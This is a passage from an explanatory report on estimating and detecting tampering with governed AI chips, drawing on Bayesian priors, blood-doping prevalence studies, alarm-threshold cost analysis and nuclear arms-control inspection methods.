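The altered chips in that example were all at one of the operator's ten sites. Inspectors who visited one random site per operator would have only a 10% chance of choosing the right one each time. Even if all ten operators were tampering this way, there would be a 35% chance that all ten visits were clean, so a clean result would set no upper bound on the tampering rate.

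### Three estimates after finding nothing

To interpret an alarm, a verifier needs an estimate of the tampering rate as well as a bound on it. The oldest method comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who used it to estimate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, given that it has risen every day so far. He started by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If inspectors have checked n chips and found them all clean, his rule gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that the next chip is tampered with. This is equivalent to adding one tampered chip and one clean chip to the count before inspections begin.

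The Jeffreys prior gives more weight to tampering rates near 0 and 100% than to rates in between. It is equivalent to having already seen half a tampered chip and half a clean one, so the estimated rate after n clean chips is 0.5/(n + 1).

Both methods start by giving the first chip a 50% chance of being tampered, which nobody believes. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, raised the same objection in a different field. Davidson was forecasting when researchers would develop AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Laplace's rule implied that they had a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten. Davidson replaced the 50% with a starting probability based on reference classes, such as how long other ambitious technologies took. If the starting probability is 1/N, the estimate after n trials without a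 success is

1 / (N + n/v)

Here v is the number of imaginary successes, which controls how quickly the estimate falls. Laplace's rule uses N = 2 and v = 1, and the Jeffreys prior uses N = 2 and v = 0.5. The last two columns below use v = 1. The first of them starts from 1 in 330, the middle case of the smuggling estimate, and the second starts from 1 in 10,000.

| Clean chips | Laplace | Jeffreys | Start at 1 in 330 | Start at 1 in 10,000 |
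|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.30% | 0.010% |
| 100 | 0.98% | 0.50% | 0.23% | 0.0099% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.050% | 0.075% | 0.0091% |
| 30,000 | 0.0033% | 0.0017% | 0.0033% | 0.0025% |

The estimates differ because each method begins with a different amount of imaginary evidence, which matters less as real inspections accumulate. The highest estimate is about 100 times the lowest after 100 clean chips, but all four are within a factor of two after 30,000. An analyst who starts at 1 in 10,000 learns almost nothing from the first 1,000 clean chips, because she would expect a clean result at that rate anyway.

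Analysts can also use Davidson's formula to check their starting probability. With v = 1 and a starting probability of 1/N, the chance of at least one success in the first N − 1 trials is 50%. An analyst who starts at 1 in 330 should be willing to bet at even odds that inspectors will find a tampered chip among the first 329 they check. If a 50% chance seems far too high, the starting probability or v is too high.

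The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. Davidson found that Laplace's rule gave a 99% chance of success in the first ten years if a trial lasted a month, but 83% if it lasted two years. For the 1,000 clean chips from ten operators, the rule gives a tampering probability of 0.1% per chip if each chip is a trial, or 8.3% per operator if each operator is a trial. Because tampering clusters, it is better to treat each operator as a trial. If the starting probability is 3% per operator, ten clean operators lower it only to 2.3%.

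The analyst must also choose when to start counting. The formula assumes a constant chance of tampering, but that chance can jump when a bypass begins to circulate. Clean chips inspected before then are poor evidence about the rate afterwards, so the verifier should restart the count, perhaps from a higher starting probability.

### Stating only part of a prior

All of these methods require a complete prior, with a probability for every possible rate, and few experts could defend one. Safety engineers had the same problem with software for systems such as nuclear reactors. They had to estimate its reliability even though it might have passed thousands of tests without a failure. They developed conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example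 of being 90% confident that the probability of a catastrophic failure is below 0.001. Infinitely many complete priors are consistent with that belief. The assessor updates all of them on the test results and reports the least favourable answer.

Suppose a verifier will say only that it is 90% sure the tampering rate is at most 0.1%. Before any inspections, the least favourable prior puts 90% probability on a rate of exactly 0.1% and 10% on a rate of 100%, so the estimated probability that a chip has been tampered with is 10.1%. If 1,000 chips are inspected and all are clean, that rules out a rate of 100%. The least favourable prior for that result keeps 90% on a rate of 0.1% but puts the other 10% on a rate of about 0.2%, and the estimate falls to 0.104%.

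The worst-case estimate can never fall below 0.1%, however many clean chips follow, because nothing the verifier said rules out a true rate of 1 in 1,000. To learn more from the inspections, the verifier has to state more of its beliefs beforehand. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes work in which engineers have some confidence that a program contains no faults. A chip verifier might similarly say that there is a 50% chance that no working bypass exists, in which case the tampering rate is zero. With that statement alone, the worst-case estimate is 0.028% after 1,000 clean chips and 0.0009% after 30,000. If the chance is 10%, the estimates are 0.11% and 0.0037%.

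The software engineers also had a clustering problem, since one failed test can make the next failure more likely. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) both extend the method to tests that may not be independent, an extension a chip verifier would also need.

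Worst-case priors concentrate their probability on one or two rates, a belief hardly anyone would hold. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) calls them "degenerate", but notes that the results approach those of ordinary Bayesian inference as the assessor specifies more of the prior. A bigger problem for chips is that overestimating tampering leads to false accusations, whereas overestimating the failure rate is a safe error when deciding whether to switch on a reactor. The verifier should therefore calculate the lowest estimate as well as the highest. After 1,000 clean chips, the statement about 1 in 1,000 allows any estimate from zero to 0.104%.

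Huckett, Irvahn and colleagues (2024) apply similar updating to nuclear treaties in *Evaluating Arms Control Treaty Monitoring System Confidence*. Their model starts from the inspecting side's prior trust in its partner and revises it as inspection data arrive. They test it on simulated data. A chip verifier could run a similar simulation before its first inspection to see how many years of clean results it would take for a trusting analyst and a suspicious one to agree.

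### Estimating doping without catching anyone

Inspectors can sometimes estimate how many chips have been tampered with without identifying which ones. Researchers have estimated how common blood doping is in athletics without confirming any individual case. Blood doping means raising the number of red blood cells, which carry oxygen, through transfusions or drugs such as erythropoietin (EPO).

Laboratories find something suspicious in only 1% to 2% of doping tests. In *Prevalence of Blood Doping in Samples Collected from Elite Track and Field*, Sottas, Robinson and colleagues (2011) explain that this share understates the rate of doping because laboratories set their tests to avoid accusing innocent athletes and so miss many guilty ones. The researchers instead looked at the spread of blood values across whole groups.

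Their simplest example uses haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen. It averages 146 grams per litre, with a standard deviation of 9, in undoped male endurance athletes of European descent who live at low altitude. Among 200 such athletes, about four should have a value above 164. If 30 did, roughly 26 of those values would need another explanation. Illness could account for very few of them, so the rate of doping would be about 13%, although nobody could say which 26 athletes had doped.

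For the real estimate, Sottas and colleagues combined seven blood measurements into one score. They had 7,289 samples from 2,737 athletes, taken between 2001 and 2009. From clinical trials, they worked out how the score is distributed in undoped people and in people taking small doses of EPO. If a share π of the samples comes from doped athletes, then at any score

observed = (1 − π) × undoped + π × doped

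Each term is the fraction of samples at or below that score. Rearranging gives

undoped − observed = π × (undoped − doped)

The gap between the undoped and observed curves is therefore π times the gap between the two reference curves. Sottas and colleagues used the largest gap between the undoped and observed curves as a minimum for π, which requires no assumption about which drug athletes took. They also calculated π itself by dividing the area between those curves by the area between the two reference curves, but this works only if the athletes doped the way participants in the trials did.

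Both methods estimated the prevalence of doping at 14% for the whole sample. The minimum estimate ranged from 1% for women from one country to 48% for men from another, and it was 18% for endurance athletes and 3% for the rest. The differences between countries are probably the most reliable result, because officials tested athletes from every country under the same protocols. Among comparable groups of women, 19 of 67 samples from one country had a score that undoped women almost never reach, compared with none of the 84 samples from a group that included another country.

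The agreement at 14% implies that at least one of the two reference curves fits some groups badly. The curves overlap, so if both were right, the area method would give the higher figure in every group. It did for men from the country with the most doping, at 78% against 48%, but not for the sample as a whole.

These are also rates for samples rather than athletes. Anti-doping officials retested athletes with abnormal values, just as export officials target suspicious buyers in end-use checks, so doped athletes probably supplied more than their share of the samples. Faiss, Saugy and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes*, avoided this bias by using blood from every athlete at the 2011 and 2013 world championships. They estimated that 18% of endurance athletes were blood doping in 2011 and 15% in 2013, a difference that could be chance.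 In one country the estimate fell from 74% to 9%.

Even with every athlete tested, the reference curve was a weak point. No population is known to be free of doping, so Faiss and colleagues had to simulate one. Training at altitude also raises red cell counts, and they didn't know which athletes had done it before the 2011 championships, so they assumed that half of the endurance athletes had. Readings were generally lower in 2013, and they corrected for this because they saw no biological reason for it. A general fall in doping would also have lowered the readings, so the correction may have hidden part of one. Small groups gave impossible results, such as a confidence interval of 63% to 114% for one country's 19 athletes.

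### How the biological passport sets its limits

The same blood score can help officials judge individuals. Since 2009 anti-doping authorities have kept an athlete biological passport, a record of each athlete's blood values over time. The first sample has to fall within limits based on the general population of athletes. A Bayesian model then combines the population's values with the athlete's own results to set personal limits for the next sample. The model accounts for sex, age, ethnicity, type of sport and altitude, according to *Athlete biological passport*.

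A simplified calculation with haemoglobin shows why this helps. If undoped athletes have a mean of 146 and a standard deviation of 9, 99% of them have values between about 123 and 169. Suppose each athlete's own values vary with a standard deviation of 5, and one athlete's first five tests average 140. The predicted range for that athlete's next value is then about 126 to 155. A reading of 160 would be suspicious for this athlete, even though it is within the range for undoped athletes in general.

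The passport flags a single value if normal variation would produce one that extreme at most 1 time in 100, and a sequence of values if the chance is at most 1 in 1,000, according to *The Influence of Training Load on Hematological Athlete Biological Passport Variables*. At the single-value threshold, almost 10% of clean athletes would trigger at least one flag in ten tests. A flag therefore only sends the profile to a panel of experts, who decide whether doping is the likely cause. The Athletics Integrity Unit tells athletes in *The Athlete Biological Passport (ABP) Explained* that nobody can fail the passport itself.

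*Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists* measured how well the experts do in a trial. Two evaluators judged 47 passports without knowing who had received EPO. Each identified 21 of the 23 doped cyclists (91.3%). Of the 24 cyclists who had taken a placebo, one evaluator wrongly suspected one and the other suspected none. But zero errors in 24 cases is still consistent with a false alarm rate of up to 12%, by the same calculation as for clean chips. To show that a chip check has a false alarm rate below 0.5%, engineers would need to run it on about 600 clean chips without a single alarm.

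### What athletes admitted in 2011

At the 2011 world championships in Daegu, South Korea, officials tested 440 athletes for doping and two were positive, a rate of 0.5%. Ulrich, Pope and colleagues asked 1,203 athletes at the same event about doping in a way that protected their anonymity, and published the results in 2018 in *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*.

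Each athlete thought of someone whose birthday they knew. If it fell on the first ten days of a month, they answered whether it was in the first half of the year. Otherwise they answered whether they had knowingly doped in the past 12 months. Only the athlete knew which question the answer belonged to. About 67.1% of birthdays lead to the doping question, and half of the remaining athletes should answer yes, so

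share answering yes = 0.671 × doping rate + 0.329 × 0.5

The estimated doping rate was 43.6%, almost 100 times the rate of positive tests, which implies that about 46% answered yes. Some athletes answered suspiciously fast, and removing the fastest 30% lowered the estimate to 30–31%. Ulrich and colleagues regard this estimate as a lower bound, because dopers had more reason than others to lie or decline to take part.

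In *Hidden figures* (2022), Petróczi, who helped run the original survey, Cruyff and colleagues think that 43.6% could be much too high. In some countries many births go unrecorded, and officials enter 1 January on forms. Anyone who thought of a person with that birthday would have gone to the birthday question and answered yes. This could raise the estimate, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. If the true rate were 21%, about 22% of the athletes would have had to think of someone with a 1 January birthday to produce 43.6%.

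The 21% comes from a second set of questions. The same athletes saw four statements about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only how many of the five were true. Each birthday statement should be true half the time, so the average would be 2 even if nobody doped. The actual average was 1.8, which means that some athletes miscounted or hid something. Petróczi and colleagues assumed that some athletes ignored the instructions and chose a low number at random. In the best-fitting model, 32% of athletes did this, and the doping rate was 21.2%, with an interval of 10% to 33%. They point out that this rate is close to the 18% from blood tests, though that figure covered only blood doping in endurance athletes.

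Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, replied that the athletes had to keep the count in their heads and may have missed some true statements. A model with that assumption gives a doping rate of at least 36.7% from the same answers. It fits the Daegu data worse than Petróczi's model does, but fits data from the 2011 Pan-Arab Games better. Both surveys at those games also asked about vitamins and other supplements. Petróczi's model put their use at 8.6%, while the original method gave about 70%, in line with other studies of elite athletes. The 8.6% figure can't be right, because Petróczi and colleagues themselves found that about 37% of athletes at doping control had declared a supplement taken in the previous few days.

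The supplement result is a strong reason to doubt the 21% estimate, but the birthday problem and the fast answers are reasons to doubt the 44%. Something near 30% seems most plausible for Daegu. Even 21% is more than 40 times the rate of positive tests, partly because the survey covered a year, while a drug may leave the body within days. But the reason for a miss doesn't matter when estimating the yearly rate. The tests' effective detection probability was only about 1% to 2%. If chip inspections also caught only 2% of tampering, it would take 1.5 million chips with clean results to put an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the tampering rate.

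### From blood samples to chip telemetry

A verifier that receives regular data from governed chips, such as reply times and power use, could estimate tampering in the way Sottas and colleagues estimated doping. It has one advantage over them, because engineers can create a clean reference population by running chips that never leave the verifier's custody. The engineers can then tamper with some of these chips and record how the readings change.

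For a check that only raises an alarm or stays silent, the calculation reduces to

tampering rate = (share of chips with alarms − false alarm rate) / (detection probability − false alarm rate)

The earlier worked example had 300 tampered chips among a million, a false alarm rate of 0.5% and a detection probability of 92%. The verifier would expect 5,000 alarms without tampering and about 5,275 with it. Chance alone would rarely produce an excess of 275, so the formula would recover the true rate of 0.03%, give or take about 0.01 percentage points. But it would give the same answer if nobody had tampered and the false alarm rate were really 0.527%. An error of a few hundredths of a percentage point in the false alarm rate is as large as the tampering rate itself, whereas doping at 14% would be detectable even if the reference curve were slightly wrong.

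Comparing groups reduces this problem, as it did with countries in athletics. An error in the false alarm rate would affect every site about equally, so a site with many tampered chips would still stand out. Since chips differ in cooling and workload, the verifier could also set separate limits for each chip, as doping testers do for each athlete. However, those limits would only reveal changes made after the chip's first reading, because any earlier alteration would be treated as part of its normal range.

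Anonymous surveys of data-centre engineers are less promising. With 1,000 respondents, the method used in Daegu has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points when the true rate is 1%. Such a survey could reveal that a third of engineers had worked on tampered chips, but it couldn't distinguish a rate of 1% from zero.

### When operators know the test

All of these estimates assume that tampering changes the readings. An operator that knows what the verifier measures will look for a bypass that leaves the readings unchanged. With such a bypass, the tampered and untampered curves coincide, and the method gives a tampering rate of zero whatever the real rate is. Anti-doping researchers have a milder form of this problem. The passport is less sensitive to small doses, as *The Critical Power Model as a Potential Tool for Anti-doping* notes, so estimates based on blood values miss some careful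 dopers. A verifier should describe its result as the rate of tampering that its checks can detect. It could also keep some measurements secret, though operators might object to data collection that they can't inspect.

Knowledge of the test can also distort comparisons between groups. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* found that doping was no more common in the sports that the US anti-doping agency considers high-risk, possibly because the agency tests athletes in those sports the most. A chip verifier that inspected suspicious operators more often might likewise find that they tampered no more than the others. That would not show that they needed less inspection, because the frequent inspections may be what deters them.

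Operators can also keep tampered chips away from inspectors. If they hide 90% of them, the detection probability falls to a tenth, and bounding the rate at 1 in 10,000 takes 300,000 clean chips instead of 30,000. If they hide all of them, no number of clean chips is enough. When Nvidia first audited Megaspeed, it found about 86,000 of at least 136,000 chips. Even if inspectors had randomly sampled those 86,000 and found every sampled chip clean, they would have learned nothing about the remaining 37%.

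Inspectors should therefore draw serial numbers from the manufacturer's shipping records rather than the operator's inventory, and treat every chip the operator can't produce as possibly tampered with. If 300 of 30,000 chips were missing and the rest were clean, the upper bound would be just over 1% instead of 0.01%. Anti-doping rules deal with the same problem by requiring athletes to say where they will be for an hour every day and by counting three missed tests within a year as a violation. A chip agreement could set a deadline for producing a chip and penalize missing it the same way as tampering.

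## How errors in the prior change alarm thresholds

A verifier learns the tampering rate slowly, through inspections, but has to set its alarm threshold before the first inspection. It may therefore use a prior that is wrong by a factor of ten or more. An analyst can calculate how much harm such an error does, which depends heavily on how good the check is and what happens after an alarm.

### The least-cost rule

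Suppose a check gives every chip a score, and tampered chips tend to score higher. The verifier can raise a false alarm, with loss C_F, or miss a tampered chip, with loss C_M. C_F is mostly inspectors' time and disruption to an honest operator.

If a chip's score makes the probability of tampering q, an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_F and silence has an expected cost of q × C_M. The alarm is cheaper if

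q / (1 − q) > C_F / C_M

By Bayes' rule, the left side is the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Writing p for the prior and dividing both sides by the prior odds gives the rule for the evidence itself:

likelihood ratio > (1 − p) / p × C_F / C_M

*Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* (Standley, Nuño and Sharpe) applies the same rule to warnings of military attack. It calculates a prior from records of wars since 1816. It multiplies a 31% yearly chance of a war between states by the share of states that were defending (62%) and the share of wars that involved today's NATO countries (46%) to get an 8.8% yearly chance of an attack on NATO. Many of those wars took place before NATO existed, so even a long record can give a doubtful prior.

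For a small prior, (1 − p)/p is almost exactly 1/p. A prior that is ten times too high therefore makes the required likelihood ratio ten times too low. The prior and the costs affect the threshold only through their product, so a verifier that overestimates the cost of a miss tenfold will set the same threshold as one that overestimates the prior tenfold.

### A fleet of a million chips

In a hypothetical population of one million governed chips, operators have tampered with 100, so the true prior is 1 in 10,000. The scores of clean chips follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Tampering shifts the mean to 4 without changing the spread. Missing one tampered chip is as bad as raising 1,000 false alarms.

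The required likelihood ratio is 9,999 / 1,000, or about 10. For these two bell curves, a score of s has a likelihood ratio of exp(4s − 8), so the best threshold is

s = 2 + ln(10) / 4 ≈ 2.58

At this threshold, the check raises about 5,000 false alarms and detects 92 of the 100 tampered chips, as in the first worked example. If each false alarm counts as one unit of loss, the total loss is about 12,700 units, of which misses account for 7,700. A verifier that never raised an alarm would miss all 100 tampered chips, for a loss of 100,000 units.

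The table shows what happens if the verifier sets its threshold using the wrong prior while the true rate stays at 1 in 10,000.

| Assumed prior | Required likelihood ratio | Score threshold | False alarms | Tampered chips detected | Cost relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 1.42 | 77,500 | 99.5% | 6.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 2.00 | 22,760 | 98% | 2.0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 2.58 | 5,000 | 92% | 1.0 |
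| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 3.15 | 810 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 3.73 | 97 | 61% | 3.1 |

A tenfold error in the prior roughly doubles the loss if it is in one direction and adds about 60% if it is in the other. A twofold error adds only 6% or 7%. The likelihood ratio rises exponentially with the score, so multiplying the required ratio by ten moves the alarm threshold by only 0.58 on the score's scale.

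Extra detections offset part of the loss from overestimating the prior. Lowering the threshold from 2.58 to 2.00 adds about 17,760 false alarms, but it also catches five more tampered chips, which avoids about 5,400 units of loss. Overestimates still lead to larger losses than underestimates here because there are so many clean chips. The worst underestimate leads to no alarms and a loss of 100,000, while the worst overestimate leads to an alarm on every clean chip and a loss of almost a million.

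### Why small errors are cheap

*Quantization of Prior Probabilities for Hypothesis Testing* (Varshney and Varshney, 2008) analyses the regret from using a mismatched prior in any test of this kind. Regret is the verifier's expected loss when it uses the assumed prior, minus the lowest expected loss it could have achieved with the true prior.

The effect of a wrong prior can be shown on a graph of expected loss against the true prior. Once the verifier sets a threshold for its assumed prior, its false alarm and miss rates are fixed, so its expected loss is a straight line. If it could reset the threshold for every true prior, its expected loss would follow a curve that bulges upwards. The line touches this curve where the assumed prior equals the true one and lies above it everywhere else. The gap between them is the regret. For small errors in the prior, the regret grows roughly with the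 square of the error, so halving the error cuts the regret to about a quarter.

This also makes early data valuable. *Minimax-Optimal Bounds for Detectors Based on Estimated Prior Probabilities* (Jiao, Zhang and Nowak, 2011) shows that when a detector estimates the prior from a sample of n cases, its excess error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. The rate is typically 1/n, so four times as much data cuts the excess to a quarter. The sample can consist entirely of cases whose true status is unknown.

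A chip verifier could use its own alarm count to check its prior. If it had assumed a prior of 1 in 1,000, it would expect about 23,720 alarms from the fleet but would get about 22,860. Chance would almost never produce a shortfall of 860, so the verifier would have good reason to lower its prior after a single round. As with estimates from chip telemetry, it would first need to know its false alarm rate very precisely.

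### Weak checks and different costs

A tenfold error in the prior does much more damage if the check is poor. The next table repeats the calculation for checks in which tampering shifts the mean score by 2 or 6 instead of 4, and for misses that are as bad as 100 or 10,000 false alarms. The true prior is still 1 in 10,000, and losses are in units of one false alarm.

| Shift in score | Cost of a miss | Lowest cost | Cost if assuming 1 in 1,000 | Cost if assuming 1 in 100,000 |
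|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,490 | 1,360 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 12,700 | 25,000 | 20,600 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 71,700 | 174,600 | 90,800 |
| 4 | 100 | 2,790 | 5,780 | 4,020 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 45,500 | 82,200 | 82,200 |

With a shift of 2, even the best threshold detects only 44% of tampered chips. A verifier that assumed a prior of 1 in 1,000 would raise about 159,000 false alarms. It would do better to switch the check off, which would cause a loss equivalent to 100,000 false alarms. A verifier that assumed 1 in 100,000 would detect fewer than 10% of tampered chips, so its check would be nearly useless but do little harm.

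With a shift of 6, assuming a prior of 1 in 1,000 still raises the cost by 85%, but that is only about 700 units. Even with a prior ten times too high, the cost with this check is less than an eighth of the cost with the shift-4 check and the correct prior. A verifier that can afford only one improvement should probably choose a better check over another panel of experts.

Changing the harm assigned to a miss has little effect on the relative loss, which stays between 1.4 and 2.1 times the minimum, but it has a large effect on the absolute loss. When a miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms, a tenfold error in the prior in either direction adds almost 37,000 units of loss. Estimating the prior carefully therefore matters most when the check is weak and misses are very harmful.

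All these figures assume that operators behave the same way whatever the threshold is. If the threshold also affects whether they tamper, the loss may not change smoothly, and Weissenberger warned that a small error near the point where deterrence fails can cause a very large loss.

### Raising an alarm and believing it

The prior also determines how far the verifier should believe an alarm, and here a tenfold error usually remains close to tenfold.

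A chip that scores exactly 4 has a likelihood ratio of about 2,980. That score would trigger an alarm at every threshold for the shift-4 check, so a verifier would respond the same way at first whichever prior it used. But the probability of tampering would be 75% under a prior of 1 in 1,000, 23% under 1 in 10,000 and 3% under 1 in 100,000. The verifier might bring charges at 75% and suspect a faulty sensor at 3%.

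An error in the prior also misleads a verifier about what share of its alarms are real. A verifier that assumed 1 in 1,000 would use the 2.00 threshold and expect about 4% of its alarms to be real, but the true share would be 0.4%. One that assumed 1 in 100,000 would expect 1%, but the true share would be 9%.

If missing a case of tampering is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the verifier minimizes expected loss by raising an alarm as soon as tampering is about 0.1% likely. At the best threshold, fewer than 2% of alarms are real, so there is about a 40% chance that the first 50 are all false. Such an alarm can justify checking the chip again, but an accusation needs a separate, much higher standard.

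If the verifier accuses an operator only when tampering is 90% likely, a single score must exceed 4.85 under the true prior. Only about a fifth of tampered chips score that high. The threshold would be 4.28 under a prior of 1 in 1,000 and 5.43 under 1 in 100,000. A verifier that relied on scores alone would therefore either accuse many innocent operators or miss most guilty ones, so inspectors need other evidence, such as a broken seal or altered firmware.

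### Four ways to act without a single prior

A verifier that can't justify a single estimate of the prior can fix the false alarm rate, prepare for the worst possible prior, prepare for the worst prior within a range, or follow each alarm with a cheap second check. The table gives the result of each option in the million-chip example, where the true prior is still 1 in 10,000 and a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms.

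| Rule | Score threshold | False alarms | Tampered chips detected | Cost relative to the correct prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prior | 2.58 | 5,000 | 92% | 1.0 |
| False alarm rate of 5% | 1.64 | 50,000 | 99% | 4.0 |
| False alarm rate of 0.1% | 3.09 | 1,000 | 82% | 1.5 |
| Worst possible prior (minimax) | 0.56 | 288,500 | 99.97% | 23 |
| Range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2.28 | 11,200 | 96% | 1.2 |
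| Range from 2.5 in a million to 2.5 in 100 | 1.55 | 61,000 | 99% | 4.9 |
| Cheap second check | 1.91, then 1.64 | 1,400 | 97% | 0.4 |

### Fixing the false alarm rate

Nuclear inspectors mostly take the first option. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) recounts that the agency's technical advisers proposed numerical goals in 1977 for four quantities: the amount of material that matters, the time to detect its diversion, the detection probability and the false alarm probability. They did not propose a number for the prior probability that a state would cheat. The advisers offered the goals as provisional guidelines rather than requirements, and the agency accepted them as such.

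Nuclear material accountants commonly raise an alarm if the discrepancy between a plant's records and its contents exceeds two or three standard deviations of the measurement error. For the chip fleet, a threshold of 2 would cost twice the minimum and a threshold of 3 about 1.4 times. Planners can also set the threshold by first choosing a detection probability. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives the example of checking fresh fuel with a 50% chance of detecting gross defects. Aiming for 50% in chip verification would produce only about 32 false alarms, but it would miss half the tampered chips and cost 3.9 times the minimum.

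A fixed false-alarm rate has practical advantages. The verifier knows roughly how many alarms it will have to investigate, operators know how often an honest fleet will trigger one, and neither side has to state a prior.

But the choice of false-alarm rate still implies a prior once the costs are known. In the million-chip example, a 5% rate is the least-cost choice only if about 1 chip in 240 has been tampered with. That rate suits a nuclear plant, where inspectors evaluate a small number of material balances, but it produces 50,000 false alarms in a fleet this large. A verifier that wants to copy the nuclear practice should calculate the prior that its chosen rate implies and check whether that prior is plausible.

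### Preparing for the worst possible prior

The minimax rule minimises the expected cost under whichever prior would make that cost highest. The verifier lowers the threshold until the cost of a false alarm times the false alarm rate equals the cost of a miss times the miss rate:

C_F × false alarm rate = C_M × miss rate

For the chip fleet, a threshold of 0.56 makes the expected cost about 288,500 units whether operators have tampered with no chips, all of them or any share in between. A wrong estimate of the tampering rate therefore can't raise the expected cost. The false alarm rate at this threshold is 29%.

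That guarantee is a very poor choice here, because its expected loss is 23 times that of using the correct prior and almost three times that of never raising an alarm. The rule gives the same threshold as a prior of 24%, the prior at which the expected loss under the best threshold is highest. No evidence in any of the reference classes suggests that operators have tampered with a quarter of all governed chips, so the verifier would be accepting the extra loss to protect itself against something it has good reason to rule out.

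### Preparing for a range of priors

*Optimal Grouping for Group Minimax Hypothesis Testing* (Varshney and Varshney, 2013) considers a decision maker who knows only that the prior lies within some range. The compromise is to choose the threshold that minimizes the largest regret in that range. Regret is a better target than expected loss, because expected loss is high at some priors whatever the verifier does.

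For any threshold based on a prior inside the range, they proved that the largest regret always occurs at one end. The best threshold therefore makes the regret equal at both ends. If J(p) is the lowest achievable cost for a prior p and the range runs from b₁ to b₂, the verifier should set its threshold as if the prior were a, where

J′(a) = (J(b₂) − J(b₁)) / (b₂ − b₁)

J′(a) is the slope of the cost curve at a, and the right side is the slope of the straight line joining the curve's two ends.

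With a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, this gives a = 1 in 3,100 and a threshold of 2.28. The regret is about 8,800 units at both ends. If the verifier used 1 in 10,000, the midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale, the regret would be 3,000 at the low end but 36,700 at the high end. When the range is wide, a value above this midpoint is safer because the same proportional error involves many more tampered chips at the high end.

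The method needs a range of tampering rates that someone is willing to defend. The widest range from the earlier decomposition, 2.5 in a million to 2.5 in a hundred, gives a threshold of 1.55 and a cost almost five times the minimum. The upper end of the range accounts for most of that cost. Evidence that rules out the highest rates is therefore more useful to the verifier than evidence about the lowest ones, and clean inspections are a good way to rule out high rates.

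### Separate thresholds for different operators

A single prior that is right on average can still lead to avoidable losses if some operators tamper more than others. Suppose high-risk operators own 100,000 of the million chips and have tampered with 90 of them, while low-risk operators have tampered with 10 of the other 900,000. The overall rate is still 1 in 10,000, and a single threshold of 2.58 still produces a loss of 12,700 units. If the verifier instead uses a threshold of 2.03 for the high-risk chips and 3.12 for the low-risk ones, the total loss falls to about 7,000 units.

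Most of that gain comes from a small number of groups. In their 2013 paper, Varshney and Varshney showed that, with the best grouping of priors, the largest regret is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of groups, so going from two groups to four would cut it to about a quarter. Their calculation assumes that the decision maker knows which group each case belongs to. A chip verifier would have to guess the group from an operator's size, ownership and record, and a high-risk operator that passed as low-risk would face the more lenient threshold.

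### A cheap second check

A second check changes what a false alarm costs, while the other three options adjust a single threshold. Suppose investigating an alarm on site costs one unit, but the verifier can first take another remote measurement for a fiftieth of a unit. The second measurement is as good as the first and independent of it, with a false alarm rate that the verifier sets at 5%.

The verifier can now use a lower first threshold, because the second check will clear most false alarms. The best first threshold is 1.91, which sends about 28,000 chips for a second measurement. About 1,400 clean chips and 97 of the 100 tampered ones then go to on-site inspection. The second measurements cost 560 units, the false alarms 1,390 and the misses 2,750, for a total of about 4,700.

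Using two checks is also the option least sensitive to errors in the prior. A verifier that assumed 1 in 1,000 would lose about 7,700 units, and one that assumed 1 in 100,000 would lose about 7,900. Both losses are well below the 12,700 units the verifier would lose with one check and a perfect prior. Even after two checks, only about 6.5% of the remaining alarms are real, so inspectors would still find no tampering on most visits.

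The advantage of using two checks depends on them failing for different reasons. If half of the first check's false alarms came from network faults that also cause false alarms in the second, about 14,600 clean chips would reach the inspection stage. The total would rise to around 17,900 units, more than with a single check. A second location check over the same network would therefore add little, but measuring power use might add a lot. A bypass that fools two similar measurements will also reduce detection below the 97% in the table.

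### Inspections with unknown probabilities

Researchers at Imperial College London and the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which builds Britain's nuclear warheads, extended the idea of a range to a whole inspection. *Confidence analysis for nuclear arms control* (Beaumont, Evans and colleagues) introduced the method, and the later *An in-depth case study* (Beaumont, Day and colleagues) presents a more detailed model.

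In this scenario, a host country presents a sealed box that it says contains a nuclear weapon. Inspectors may not look inside. They use an information barrier, a device that measures the box's radiation and shows a green light if it detects plutonium of the agreed composition, and a red light otherwise. The host builds the devices and might tamper with them, so inspectors choose devices at random from a pool, use one or two, and take others away to examine for tampering. The host might also put plutonium in the box without a weapon.

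The researchers connected these events in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event's probability depends on the events that lead to it. They left some of the probabilities free to take any value within stated limits. A program called a constraint solver searched for the values that would make a given result as high or as low as possible.

The host's method of cheating was one of the unknowns that mattered most. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (Beaumont and Huth, 2017) calculated that the chance of finding a tampered device could range from almost zero to 19.7%. It was close to the maximum if the host usually tampered with devices, whether or not it also used substitute plutonium, and close to zero if the host relied on substitute plutonium alone. Inspectors can't find tampering that hasn't happened, so the paper recommended also using a portal monitor, which detects radioactive material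 entering or leaving the building.

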